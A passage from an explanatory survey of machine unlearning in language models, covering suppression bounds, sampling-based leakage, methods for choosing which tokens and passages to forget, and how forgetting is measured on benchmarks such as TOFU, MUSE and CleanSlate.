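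If the probability of each of 50 tokens in a 100-token passage is capped at $\rho = 0.5$, the chance of an exact copy is at most $0.5^{50}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-16}$, even if the other 50 tokens are certain. So a developer who wants to prevent long verbatim copies doesn't need to make every token unlikely, or any token very unlikely.

MASC trains on a margin between logits:

$$m_t = z_{y_t} - \log \sum_{v \in S_t} e^{z_v}$$

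The condition $\tilde p_t \le \rho$ is the same as $m_t \le \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, a limit of zero when $\rho = 0.5$. The margin is easier to train on than the probability. When a memorised token has a probability close to one, a large change in its logit hardly moves the probability but moves the margin by the full amount. The loss is zero until the margin exceeds the limit minus a small buffer, and then grows in proportion to the excess. MASC therefore pushes down a high-probability token at full strength and leaves a sufficiently suppressed one alone. Gradient ascent does nearly the reverse, pushing least on the tokens with the highest probability.

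A second loss term keeps predictions on the retain set close to the original model's. During training, the program takes 8 to 16 texts from the forget set and measures the share of their positions still above the threshold. Training ends when the average share falls to $\alpha$. When the task was to forget a tenth of TOFU's authors, training took about 80 steps and 88 seconds, while six other methods took between 305 and 983 seconds. The overlap with the true answers fell to 0.37, near the retrained model's 0.40, though it varied considerably between runs. MASC also came close to the retrained model's scores on questions about the Harry Potter books. It did much more damage on the MUSE news articles, cutting the score on retained knowledge from 54.9 to 23.1.

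### What the bound leaves open

These experiments used looser settings than the worked example. For TOFU, $\rho$ was 0.7 and $\alpha$ was 0.475. A fifty-token answer that meets that condition has at most about a 0.007% chance of being reproduced exactly, but for a ten-token answer the limit is 12%. A given answer also need not meet the condition, because the stopping rule uses an average over a few texts. Nearly half of those texts could remain untouched if the others were fully suppressed.

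The bound also doesn't prevent copying under greedy decoding. With $\rho = 0.7$, every true token can have a probability of 69% and still satisfy the condition, and a greedy model would then reproduce the text exactly. The paper includes a setting, $\beta$, that multiplies the logits before the comparison. As $\beta$ grows, the condition approaches a requirement that the true token be no more likely than the most likely alternative. The researchers used a $\beta$ of 5 for the news articles but 1 for TOFU and the books, where the bound applies only to sampling.

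A single fact may occupy only one or two tokens of a long answer. If "mechanic" is at one of the uncontrolled positions, the bound doesn't limit its probability. The bound also doesn't cover rewordings, as the paper acknowledges. If a fact can be worded a million ways, and each wording has a one in ten million chance of appearing, the model would state the fact 10% of the time.

One of the paper's experiments shows that the bound is only loosely tied to content. The group size $k$ does not appear in the formula, so changing it doesn't affect the guarantee. But raising $k$ from 10 to 1,000 increased the overlap with the true answers on TOFU from 0.30 to 0.64. A larger group of rival tokens has a larger combined weight, so the true token needs less suppression to meet the condition.

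### When only the opening is suppressed

How the loss is spread over a passage matters as much as its total. Suppose a sensitive passage has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 before unlearning. One method might lower only the first token's probability, to 0.02, while another lowers all ten probabilities to 0.6.

| Token probabilities | Total loss | Chance of the passage when sampling | Chance of the rest once the first token is there | Greedy decoding |
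|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 each | 1.1 | 35% | 39% | Copies it |
| 0.02, then 0.9 each | 4.9 | 0.8% | 39% | Does not |
| 0.6 each | 5.1 | 0.6% | 1% | Copies it |

In the last two rows, the passage has almost the same loss and almost the same chance of appearing in a sampled answer, but the suppression fails in different ways. With all ten tokens at 0.6, greedy decoding produces the passage every time. With only the first token suppressed, greedy decoding doesn't produce it, provided some other first token has a probability above 2%. But a user who samples a hundred answers still has about a 54% chance of seeing the passage. And if the first token gets into the text some other way, perhaps because the user dictates how the answer should begin, the model is as likely to produce the rest as it was before the suppression.

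Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, report this pattern in models after unlearning. Greedy decoding consistently avoids the first sensitive token, but when sampling produces it, the model gives the tokens that follow much higher probabilities. The researchers drew 500 answers per question and examined those that leaked. One question was about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which a BBC article in the forget set lists as £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave "4" a probability of 18%, and it later gave the final "0" a probability of 86%.

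These figures are averages over only two leaking answers. Part of the rise also doesn't come from memory, since any model trained on text containing prices would give "0" a high probability after "£45.5". The 64% for the "5" in "45" is better evidence, because general patterns in prices do little to favor that digit.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tests this more directly. One TOFU question asks for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a given date. The researchers supplied the opening of the answer, which repeated the place and date and stopped just before the name, and let the model continue. The measured leakage was 0.9 and stayed high throughout unlearning, even though the model had largely stopped producing that opening on its own. They conclude that standard unlearning mainly suppresses the sentence template and leaves the name largely intact.

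Gradient ascent may suppress the first token of a memorised answer much more than the later ones, because the gradient on a token's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. A model usually has several ways to begin an answer, so the first token of the recorded one may have a probability of only 70%, while later tokens in a memorised sentence have 99%. The gradient is then 0.3 for the first token and 0.01 for the later ones. As the first token's probability falls, its gradient grows towards one, so the imbalance gets worse. NPO does not correct this, because its weight depends on the probability of the whole answer, so a steep fall at one token weakens the updates to all the others. This account assumes that each logit can change independently, and the shared weights in a real network could alter the result.

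### A loss of 60

A model can keep giving harmful answers even when its loss on them is very high. In the clearest example, the early experiment by Yao and colleagues mentioned above, the model still gave such answers after the loss had passed 60. Asked whether thin or fat people look better, it wrote a crude but readable paragraph about body shapes. The researchers contrast this with classification, where the loss on the forget set is often a strong indicator of success. They advise continuing for three to five times as many batches after the loss has risen sharply.

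They did not test why the harmful answers continued, so any explanation is interpretation. Part of the explanation may be that their formula adds up the losses of all the tokens in an answer. If the reported figure of 60 is such a sum, it is less extreme than it looks. A Llama model's loss on amateur fiction was 2.56 nats per token, and at that rate an unfamiliar text of only 24 tokens reaches 61. The harmful answer would then have become about as improbable as any sentence the model had never seen. If the figure is instead an average per token, this explanation fails.

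A high total loss might also come mostly from a few extremely unlikely tokens, while the rest of the answer remains easy for the model to continue.

The most likely explanation, with either unit, is that the loss measures only one recorded answer to a prompt that has countless harmful answers. Someone who asks for insults about smelly hair can get a new one every time. A loss of 60 can make the recorded insult practically impossible while leaving the others possible, and the squeezing effect may even make some of them more likely.

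The model also probably hadn't forgotten anything specific when the harmful answers stopped, after about 1,000 batches. When asked at that stage which language all people in Europe speak, it repeated a heading for the answer without ever giving an answer. The harmful answers may have stopped because the model could no longer answer questions. The evidence is a loss curve and sample replies from one small model, OPT-1.3B, so the exact batch counts probably don't apply to other models.

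### Training on the model's own answers

If unlearning fails because training scores a fixed text while the model writes its own, a natural remedy is to train on what the model writes. *CUSE* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, makes the general argument that forgetting based on fixed responses can stop matching the model's current behaviour and miss new ways of disclosing the information. The BS-S variant in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* already samples whole answers from the model for this reason.

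Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a procedure called RULE (robust unlearning under leak@k), named after their measure of leakage over repeated samples. It starts from a model that has been through ordinary unlearning. On TOFU, each round then has three steps:

1. The model writes 20 answers to every question in the forget set and 5 to every question in the retain set.
2. A separate language model checks which answers imply the true one. Leaking answers join the forget set, and correct answers about other authors join the retain set.
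3. The model trains for five more epochs on the enlarged sets.

The researchers repeat this for three rounds. If the model has written "The author's father worked as a mechanic", that sentence is now in the forget set, so teacher forcing scores "mechanic" after the words the model itself wrote before it.

On TOFU, ordinary gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set left 26% of sampled answers leaking, and RULE reduced this to 0.1%. Even with 128 answers sampled per question, only about 4% of questions produced a leak. RULE also scored slightly higher on retained authors than the retrained model did. But the retrained model "leaks" in 17% of its answers, presumably through lucky guesses and true answers that are vague or easy to infer. A model that almost never gives the true answer has learned to avoid it, which may reveal the deletion. The same kind of automatic check selected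 the training answers and scored the final ones, so leaks it misses would go undetected in both.

The gain was smaller on the MUSE news articles. The overlap between one sampled answer and the truth got slightly worse, rising from 0.12 in the model RULE started from to 0.15. For the most revealing of 128 answers, the overlap improved, falling from 0.79 to 0.68. The smaller gain may be partly because the training questions for the news differed from the test questions, whereas on TOFU the procedure trains on the questions it has to forget.

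#### The cost of sampling

Ordinary unlearning on TOFU took 10 minutes. With RULE it took about two hours, including one hour for the model to generate answers. Rare leaks make this extra time harder to avoid, because RULE can't suppress an answer it hasn't sampled. The ten-token passage with a 0.8% chance of appearing would have only a 14% chance of turning up at least once in 20 samples, and a 37% chance in three rounds of 20.

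Much of the sampling also teaches the model almost nothing. In *Replay What Matters*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study Reinforcement Unlearning, a different method also abbreviated as RULE. It rewards the model for refusing questions about the forget set and for answering neighbouring ones. The method learns from differences in reward among several answers to the same question, so a question the model already handles well gives almost no signal. It uses failed answers to difficult questions for one update, then discards them. Storing these failures and training on them again raised the score for retained knowledge on the Harry Potter books from 46.3 to 56.2, and added only 5% to 11% to the training time across three benchmarks. On TOFU, where fewer questions stayed difficult, it helped little.

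#### Correcting every token of the model's own answer

*LEAF-OPD* (Pang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) takes less compute because it needs only one sampled answer per question at each step. Much like DUET, it uses a teacher model with a private instruction to refuse. The student writes an answer without seeing that instruction, then learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at every position of the answer.

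The teacher also had the first-token problem. For a question about where the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, the instruction made the first token of the true answer much less likely, but the effect faded quickly as more of that answer appeared in the text. So although the teacher refused when it wrote its own reply, it hardly corrected the student once the student had begun to state the fact. After a short period of extra training on refusals, the teacher made the true answer less likely from beginning to end.

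Training the student on only the first token, with the original, weak teacher, gave Llama 2 an overlap of 0.45 with the true answers, compared with 0.04 when the same teacher corrected every position. Training on all positions did better in three of four comparisons, across two models and two versions of the loss. With the strengthened teacher, the overlap fell to 0.003 on both models. That is far below the retrained model's 0.4, because the student refuses where a retrained model would guess. Training took 20 minutes, compared with 5 to 10 for the simpler methods.

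Sampling from the student can also leave some continuations uncorrected. Once the student opens with a refusal, it no longer writes "Her father was a", so later training no longer corrects what would follow those words. Results on RWKU, a benchmark that tests whether models can forget real celebrities, are consistent with this. After LEAF-OPD, the overlap with the true answers was 5.9 out of 100 on ordinary questions, 13.1 when the model had to fill in a blank in a sentence, and 29.2 on questions designed to get around the unlearning.

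## Which words and passages have to be forgotten?

The forget set for an image classifier is a list of pictures with one label each, and every term of the forget loss applies to a label that the model should stop giving. In a language model's forget set, most tokens are ordinary grammar that the model still needs, so someone has to decide which tokens to suppress. If the request names a song or a book, someone also has to find the relevant passages.

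### A penalty on every word

This example again uses the answer "Her father was a mechanic", with each word as one token. Gradient ascent gives every token's loss the same weight, so the push on each logit is again proportional to $1-p$. The probabilities in this table are invented but plausible for a memorised answer.

| Word | Probability | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| Her | 70% | 0.30 |
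| father | 98% | 0.02 |
| was | 85% | 0.15 |
| a | 97% | 0.03 |
| mechanic | 90% | 0.10 |

The pushes add up to 0.60, and only a sixth of that falls on "mechanic". The rest trains the model not to write "was" after "Her father", or "a" after "Her father was". Answers about the retained authors contain the same phrases, and the same weights produce them, so those answers get worse too. The damage also accumulates, because a model trains on 400 answers to forget 20 of TOFU's authors. Words like "was" and "a" probably occur in most of them, while "mechanic" may occur in two or three. A retain loss raises the probabilities of the common words again, but then the two losses partly cancel each other.

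A classifier would have this problem only if each cat picture also had several other labels, such as "photograph" and "indoors", that the model had to keep using.

### Four ways to choose the words

One solution is to have another language model read each answer and mark the informative words. Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, give ChatGPT a question and its answer and ask for the words that directly answer the question. They tell it to leave out the author's name unless the question asks for it. If the question is about an occupation, for example, ChatGPT should mark only "mechanic" and leave out words like "father". The marking is fairly stable. In three runs on a small part of TOFU, any two runs shared 87% to 91% of the words that either had marked.

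Which words are marked under this rule depends on the question. If the question is about the mother's job and the answer is "Her mother was a florist and her father a mechanic", ChatGPT would probably leave "mechanic" unmarked because it doesn't answer the question. The method also requires the developer to show private text to another model.

Some texts were too long for ChatGPT, so for these the researchers used DistilBERT, a small model that predicts missing words. They hid one word at a time and marked it for forgetting if DistilBERT failed to predict it. This rule could miss private facts that are easy to predict. If a text said that someone's father was a teacher and DistilBERT predicted "teacher", the rule would treat the word as general language and leave it unmarked.

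Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, need no second model. Their method, TokenUnlearn, hides all the nouns in the question and measures how much the log-probability of each answer token changes:

$$\Delta_i = \left|\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) - \log p(y_i \mid \tilde x, y_{<i})\right|$$

Here $x$ is the question, $\tilde x$ is the question with its nouns hidden, and $y_{<i}$ is the answer up to token $i$. The final score is 70% this change and 30% the entropy of the model's prediction, with both rescaled from 0 to 1. The entropy is included to catch facts that the model has learned only weakly. TokenUnlearn selects the top 20% of tokens in each answer, which is one word of the five in the example.

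If hiding the nouns lowers the probability of "mechanic" from 90% to 5%, its log-probability falls by 2.9. But "father" might fall from 98% to 10%, a drop of 2.3, because the question no longer identifies the person it is about. The method would choose "mechanic", with "father" close behind. It could choose the wrong words if the answer repeated the author's name. The model would be unlikely to predict a name hidden in the question, so the tokens of a long name might fill the whole 20%. Wu and Zhou mention facts expressed through pronouns or indirect references as a weak point.

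*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) ranks the tokens of a text by probability and, by default, selects the least likely half. Hu and colleagues argue that names, dates and other specific details are harder to predict than grammar. They expect these details to be less likely than the words around them even in a memorised text, where every token is likely.

SHRED would fail on the mechanic sentence if it selected two of the five words, because it would choose the least likely ones, "Her" and "was", and miss the job. Those two words are unlikely because the answer could have begun or continued in other ways, while the model knows the job well. Hu and colleagues recognise part of this problem. SHRED skips the first tokens of a document, which have low probabilities because the model has little context. With a question and answer, however, it skips only the question, so it can still select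 the first word of the answer.

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, start from the reason for sparing common words, which is that suppressing them makes the model worse on the retain set. Let $R(\theta)$ be the retain loss of a model with weights $\theta$, and $R^\star$ its lowest possible value. Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the forget loss on token $i$, and $\ell_{\min}$ the lowest value it can take. The token's retain conflict is

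$$\kappa_i = \min_\theta \left[\, R(\theta) - R^\star + \ell_i(\theta) - \ell_{\min} \,\right]$$

If this conflict is close to zero, some model can suppress the token and still do about as well as possible on the retain set. The conflict should be close to zero for "mechanic" in an answer about this author, but not for "a". Computing it exactly would require training a separate model for every token, so their method, ATWU (alternating token-weighted unlearning), learns a weight for each token while it unlearns.

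A harmless adjective that appears in no retained answer would also have a low conflict, so ATWU could select it by mistake. More fundamentally, a sufficiently flexible model could avoid "a" only in answers about this one author, without doing worse on the retain set. Even "a" would then have a low conflict under this definition. Yüce and colleagues assume a clear gap between the two kinds of token, but they accept that this assumption may hold only approximately in real language.

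The table shows how the four rules would treat the sentence. The TokenUnlearn column shows only the change in log-probability, because entropy would not affect the choice here.

| Word | ChatGPT's marking | TokenUnlearn | SHRED | ATWU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her | keep | 0.6, keep | 70%, suppress | high conflict, keep |
| father | keep | 2.3, keep | 98%, keep | high conflict, keep |
| was | keep | 0.1, keep | 85%, suppress | high conflict, keep |
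| a | keep | 0.0, keep | 97%, keep | high conflict, keep |
| mechanic | suppress | 2.9, suppress | 90%, keep | low conflict, suppress |

Yüce and colleagues tested several rules for scoring tokens on real TOFU answers, measuring how often each rule scored an informative token above an ordinary one. Guessing would give 50%. ATWU's learned weights reached 75%, and ranking tokens by entropy gave about 67%. In an answer about two parents' professions, the entropy rule gave high scores to "respectable", "both" and "had".

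A rule that favours the most likely tokens scored only 33%. Reversing that order, much as SHRED does, would score about 67%, so SHRED's rule is probably better than the mechanic example suggests, though far from reliable. This test used Zhou and colleagues' labels as the correct answers. A language model produced those labels, so the scores partly measure agreement with that model.

### What the losses do with the chosen words

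Marking the right words doesn't fully protect the others. When Zhou and colleagues applied NPO only to the words ChatGPT had marked, the loss on the unmarked words still rose, because the same weights produce both. Their own method, targeted preference optimisation (TPO), therefore trains on the unmarked words as well. With $\hat y$ for the marked words and $\bar y$ for the rest, the loss is

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|\hat y|}\sum_{i\in\hat y}\left(z_i^{\mathrm{ref}} - z_i\right)\right) - \log P(\bar y \mid x)$$

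where $z_i^{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $z_i$ are the token's logits before and during unlearning, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The first term lowers the logit of "mechanic" and levels off once it is well below its original value. The second is ordinary training on "Her father was a". If ChatGPT or DistilBERT has missed a private word, this second term trains the model to remember it.

NPO can also lower a word's probability by raising the logits of other words. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by working on the word's logit directly, but lowering every logit by the same amount would satisfy the first term of their loss without changing any probability.

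TokenUnlearn can use almost any existing loss. It either sums the loss over the selected tokens only or weights all tokens by their scores, and it adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. Wu and Zhou combined it with gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and weighted gradient ascent. Weighted gradient ascent multiplies each token's log-probability by a power of its probability, $p^{\gamma}\log p$, so a token's effect on the update fades as the token becomes unlikely.

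SHRED trains the model to match an edited copy of its own original predictions:

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\!\left(q_t \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

KL measures the difference between two distributions, and SHRED computes it over only the most likely tokens. At a selected position, the target $q_t$ is the original prediction with the true token removed and the rest scaled up. If the true token "mechanic" had 90% and "baker" had 2%, the target for "baker" is 20%. At the other positions, $q_t$ is the original prediction unchanged. These positions take the place of a retain set, so SHRED doesn't need one.

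A stronger version of SHRED, meant to handle paraphrases, also removes the most likely tokens at each selected position until the removed tokens cover 90% of the probability. But if "mechanic" alone has 90%, it removes no other token, and "repairman" remains. The stronger version therefore adds least for the facts that the model predicts most confidently.

ATWU's loss contains the learned weights $g_i$, which lie between 0 and 1:

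$$\alpha R(\theta) + \gamma \sum_i g_i\, p_i^{\beta g_i} \log p_i + \lambda_H \sum_i H(g_i) + \lambda_\rho\left(\bar g - \rho\right)^2$$

The first term is the retain loss, and the second suppresses tokens in proportion to their weights. The third uses entropy to push each weight towards 0 or 1, and the last keeps the average weight $\bar g$ near a chosen budget $\rho$. The weight of token $i$ is $g_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i)$, where $h_i$ is the model's internal representation at that token and $w$ is a list of numbers that the method learns. All token weights start at one half.

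Training alternates between updating the model and updating the scorer. The scorer can reduce the total loss by moving weight to tokens whose probability the model has already lowered. The retain loss keeps pushing the probability of "a" back up but doesn't counteract the drop for "mechanic", so the scorer moves weight from "a" to "mechanic".

### How much the choice helps

In Zhou and colleagues' tests on TOFU, marking alone helped only sometimes. The table shows results for forgetting 5% of the authors without training on the retain set. Forget quality is TOFU's test of the unlearned model against the retrained one, and both scores range from 0 to 1.

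| Method | Llama 2 7B: forget quality | Llama 2 7B: usefulness | Llama 3.2 3B: forget quality | Llama 3.2 3B: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.63 |
| NPO on every word | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| NPO on marked words | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| TPO | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Most of the gain came from TPO's loss, which protects the unmarked words. The comparison somewhat favours TPO, because the researchers tuned its $\beta$ and left NPO's at the default. TPO did poorly on the MUSE news articles, where DistilBERT chose the words. Even with training on the retain set, the score on questions about the removed articles fell only from 63.7 to 54.7, while the retrained model scored 31.7.

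Wu and Zhou measured how much of an answer a model can complete exactly from a short opening, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Llama 2 was trained to forget a tenth of TOFU's authors, restricting NPO to the selected tokens lowered this score from 0.21 to 0.08 on the forgotten authors and raised it from 0.47 to 0.66 on the retained authors. Of the selection sizes tested, 20% of the tokens worked best. With 10%, the model forgot less, and with 60%, the results approached those of whole-sequence training.

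The benefit was much smaller on WMDP, where the model has to forget a whole field of knowledge. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 34.7% with ordinary NPO to 32.8%, and accuracy on general knowledge rose from 54.8% to 56.9%.

Hu and colleagues also varied the share of selected tokens, from 10% to 100%. SHRED gave the best balance of forgetting and usefulness at 50% to 75%, and did worse when it suppressed every token. On TOFU, it lowered the average probability of the forgotten answers to 0.06 with a usefulness score of 0.64. The corresponding figures for NPO with a retain set were 0.29 and 0.56.

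Keeping "Her father was a" in place preserves the grammar but doesn't protect the model's answers about other people. The probability it gave to correct answers about authors it was meant to remember dropped from 0.99 to 0.74.

Yüce and colleagues used a stricter measure, in which a language model graded the answers to reworded questions and only the most revealing answer counted. Their main score is the percentage reduction in revealed knowledge minus the percentage loss of knowledge about the retained authors. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, ATWU scored 91.7 and weighted gradient ascent on every token scored 62.1. The scores were closer, at 58.7 and 51.9, in a test on ten real public figures with a smaller model.

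They also separated the effect of the words from that of the loss, using a one-billion-parameter model and the labels of Zhou and colleagues as the correct choice:

| Tokens suppressed | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every token | Weighted gradient ascent | 41.5 |
| Correct tokens | Gradient ascent | 39.5 |
| Correct tokens | Weighted gradient ascent | 86.2 |
| ATWU's learned weights | Weighted gradient ascent | 58.5 |
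| ATWU's learned weights | ATWU's own loss | 78.1 |

Plain gradient ascent applied only to the correct tokens scored slightly lower than the better loss applied to every token. With the better loss, which stops pushing on words that are already unlikely, targeting only the correct tokens more than doubled the score. Each figure comes from a single run.

Careful tuning also narrowed some of the gaps between methods. RMU, which doesn't choose tokens, scored 85.9 on the larger model after the researchers searched for good settings. Part of the advantage that papers report for choosing tokens may therefore come from comparisons with poorly tuned methods.

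### From a title to a forget set

Every method so far assumes that someone has collected the texts to be forgotten. Collecting the examples is easy in class forgetting, because the labels identify the pictures. A songwriter who wants a chatbot to stop reproducing a song can supply the title and lyrics, but not a list of the training documents that contain them.

Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, call this step forget-set curation. They searched one collection of training text for Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up". Matches at least five words long covered 94% of the lyrics, and matches at least 25 words long covered 56%. The matching text came from at least 147 documents. The lyrics turn up in unexpected places, including a file of computer code, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a restaurant review.

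A work can also contain text older than itself. About a fifth of The Weeknd's "Red Terror" matches text in a collection that predates the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. Removing every passage that matches the song would also remove the poem.

#### How CleanSlate works

The CleanSlate benchmark contains 4,616 songs from the American charts of 1970 to 2025, and 50 books. It splits each work into overlapping windows of 200 characters. The model receives the first 100 characters of a window, and the window counts as extractable if the model gives the exact next 100 a probability of at least 0.1%. In each unlearning request, a model must stop reproducing 50 works, each with at least 5% of its windows extractable from that model. For one model, only 38 works qualified.

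A curator, meaning a procedure for choosing the forget set, then selects the text for unlearning. Jha and colleagues compared three kinds:

- Keyword search ranks passages in the training data by the words they share with the work.
- Exact matching finds the longest strings that the work and the training data have in common.
- The evaluation-aware curator skips the search and uses every window of the work itself, including those in the test.

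After unlearning, the benchmark counts how many extractable windows can no longer be extracted, both from the requested works and from all the others. It also includes 12,088 questions about the contents of the works, since a model that no longer reproduces *Harry Potter* should still be able to answer questions about the story, such as where Harry sleeps.

#### Weak suppression and collateral damage

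The first tests used SimNPO, a variant of NPO that needs no copy of the original model, on six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Exact matching removed only 21.6% of the extractable windows in the requested works on average, and 26.2% of those in other works. The evaluation-aware curator removed 99.4% of the windows in the requested works, but also 86.3% of those in other works. Accuracy on the questions about the works fell by 6.5 percentage points on average, and by 21.9 points on one model that had started at about 35%.

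The weak result for exact matching depended heavily on the unlearning method. Jha and colleagues reused the same forget sets with RMU and with UNDIAL, which trains a model to match its own earlier predictions after lowering the logit of every true token. The table shows averages over three of the smaller models, and its last column gives the average change on six tests of general ability, in percentage points.

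| Curator | Unlearning method | Removed from requested works | Removed from other works | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Keyword search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Keyword search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Exact matching | SimNPO | 7.9% | 20.6% | −0.4 |
| Exact matching | UNDIAL | 84.5% | 79.0% | −2.0 |
| Exact matching | RMU | 34.8% | 44.3% | −17.6 |
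| Evaluation-aware | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Evaluation-aware | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| Evaluation-aware | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

The keyword search used a sample of general training text. A second search, of the smaller collection also used for exact matching, gave similar results.

The text from exact matching was therefore good enough for UNDIAL to suppress passages strongly. But every combination that removed most of the requested passages also removed most of the other passages. UNDIAL with the evaluation-aware curator left general ability intact on average, so the model could still reason and answer questions even though it had largely stopped reproducing songs and books.

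Jha and colleagues suggest that passages from different works may be linked inside the model or depend on overlapping training text. The retain set may also explain part of the damage. It contained 1,646 Wikipedia passages, so nothing in the training directly protected other lyrics. A retain set of other songs might have made the suppression more selective, but the researchers used the same set throughout.

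The curators also differed in how much text they supplied. For the largest model, exact matching produced 6,187 windows and the evaluation-aware curator produced 67,323. Because the number of passes through the data was fixed, the larger forget set required many more training steps. Some of the difference between the two curators under SimNPO may therefore come from the amount of training rather than the choice of passages.

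Some songs may not be in the training data at all. The Weeknd's "Drive" came out in 2025, after the training data for two of the models had been collected. Both models still gave high probabilities to parts of its chorus, because the chorus repeats itself and the first 100 characters of a window already contained nearly the same words as the next 100.

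## How can anyone tell that a language model has forgotten?

After unlearning, researchers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and a separate test set, then compare each figure with the retrained model's. For each set, Cadet and colleagues divide one model's accuracy by the other's, so that a ratio of 1 means the two are equal. They then add up the three deviations from 1.

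A model can keep traces of the forget set that accuracy doesn't measure. A classifier may label both a new picture and a training picture correctly but be more confident about the training picture. Membership inference attacks use this difference. In a simple version, the tester takes equal numbers of pictures from the forget set and pictures the model has never seen, computes the model's loss on each, and trains a small program to tell the two groups apart by their losses. If the program is right only half the time, it can't distinguish the forget set from new data.

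Di and colleagues ran both kinds of test after removing a random tenth of CIFAR-10:

| Model | Accuracy on forget set | Accuracy on retain set | Accuracy on test set | Attack's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 91.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 50.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 99.4% | 99.5% | 94.6% | 55.0% |
| Random relabelling | 97.2% | 100% | 94.1% | 52.2% |
| Di and colleagues' method | 94.1% | 98.8% | 92.2% | 53.5% |

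Their own method came closest to the retrained model on the forget and test sets, but the attack worked better against it than against random relabelling, so one test isn't enough even for a classifier.

The attack's accuracy should also be compared with its accuracy on the retrained model. When Di and colleagues removed a whole class, the attack was 99% accurate against the retrained model, which had never seen that class. The unseen pictures used for comparison all came from other classes, so the attack was probably detecting the class rather than whether a picture had been in the training data.

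Stronger attacks test each example separately, using many models trained with and without it. For one attack, Cadet and colleagues trained 64 image classifiers and made 640 unlearned models from them. Qiu and colleagues consider membership inference unsuitable for large language models because it typically needs many such extra models. Attacks that use only the loss, like the privacy test in MUSE, need less computation and remain possible for language models.

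Classifiers are also easier to test, because running a picture through the network once (a forward pass) gives the probability of every label. With a language model, the tester has to either choose some texts and measure their probability or judge an answer that the model writes.

### Scoring one answer

The most direct score is the probability of the recorded answer $a$ to a question $q$. Long answers are always less probable than short ones, so Maini and colleagues correct for the number of tokens:

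$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}$$

This score is a kind of average probability per token, so ordinary words can dominate it. Suppose the first four words of "Her father was a mechanic" each have a probability of 95%, and unlearning lowers the probability of "mechanic" from 90% to 1%. The score falls only from 0.94 to 0.38. It also doesn't cover other wordings of the same fact.

ROUGE measures the word overlap between an answer the model has written and the recorded answer. TOFU uses ROUGE-L recall, which divides the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both answers by the length of the recorded answer. The table shows this score for four possible replies about the mechanic.

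| Reply | ROUGE-L recall | Reveals the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Her father was a mechanic | 1.0 | Yes |
| Her father was a baker | 0.8 | No |
| He repaired cars for a living | 0.2 | Yes |
| (an empty line) | 0 | No |

The same thing happens in real tests. Reisizadeh and colleagues show a model that gave fantasy, instead of historical fiction, as the genre of the invented author Carmen Montenegro. The reply scored 0.8 because it copied the rest of the correct sentence. A similarity score based on numerical representations of the two sentences didn't detect the error either, at 0.83.

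Very low overlap is a warning sign too. In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), several methods scored far below the retrained model on ROUGE because their answers were mostly nonsense.

#### The truth ratio

TOFU's truth ratio is the comparison, described earlier, between false answers and a reworded true one. With $\tilde a$ for the reworded answer and $A$ for a set of five false answers in a similar format, it is

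$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Using a paraphrase matters because training may have raised the probability of the exact recorded wording. If the model favours the true answer, $R$ is well below 1.

Even a retrained model assigns higher probability to some trades or genres than to others, so a ratio of 1 in every case does not show that a model has forgotten. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) found that one version of its method produced many ratios close to 1, while the retrained model's were more extreme. A second version with more extreme ratios matched the retrained model better.

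TOFU compares the unlearned model with the retrained one using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap, at any value, between the two models' shares of questions with a ratio below that value. "Forget quality" is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues treat a forget quality above 0.05 as evidence of meaningful forgetting.

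Too few questions can also produce a high p-value. For a forget set of two authors and 40 questions, the standard approximation for this test puts the 0.05 threshold at a gap of about 30 percentage points. For 20 authors and 400 questions, the threshold is about 10 points. An unlearned model that differs from the retrained model by the same amount in both cases could therefore pass on the small forget set and fail on the large one.

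The truth ratio also uses only prepared sentences, so a model can pass the test and still write gibberish. Maini and colleagues found that on the larger forget sets, the models with high forget quality had become unusable. Developers outside a benchmark also have no retrained model to compare with. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) points out that without one, it is hard to know when to stop, since forget quality can fall again if unlearning continues too long.

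#### Extraction strength and judges

Extraction strength measures how little of the recorded answer a model must be given to complete the rest exactly. If the model needs "Her father" to produce "was a mechanic", it has supplied three of the five words, and the score is 0.6. This detects a model that doesn't produce the opening but can still produce the rest. However, the match must be exact to the end. If the recorded answer were "Her father was a mechanic in Lyon" and the model wrote "Paris" instead of "Lyon", the score would be zero even though the output revealed the father's job.

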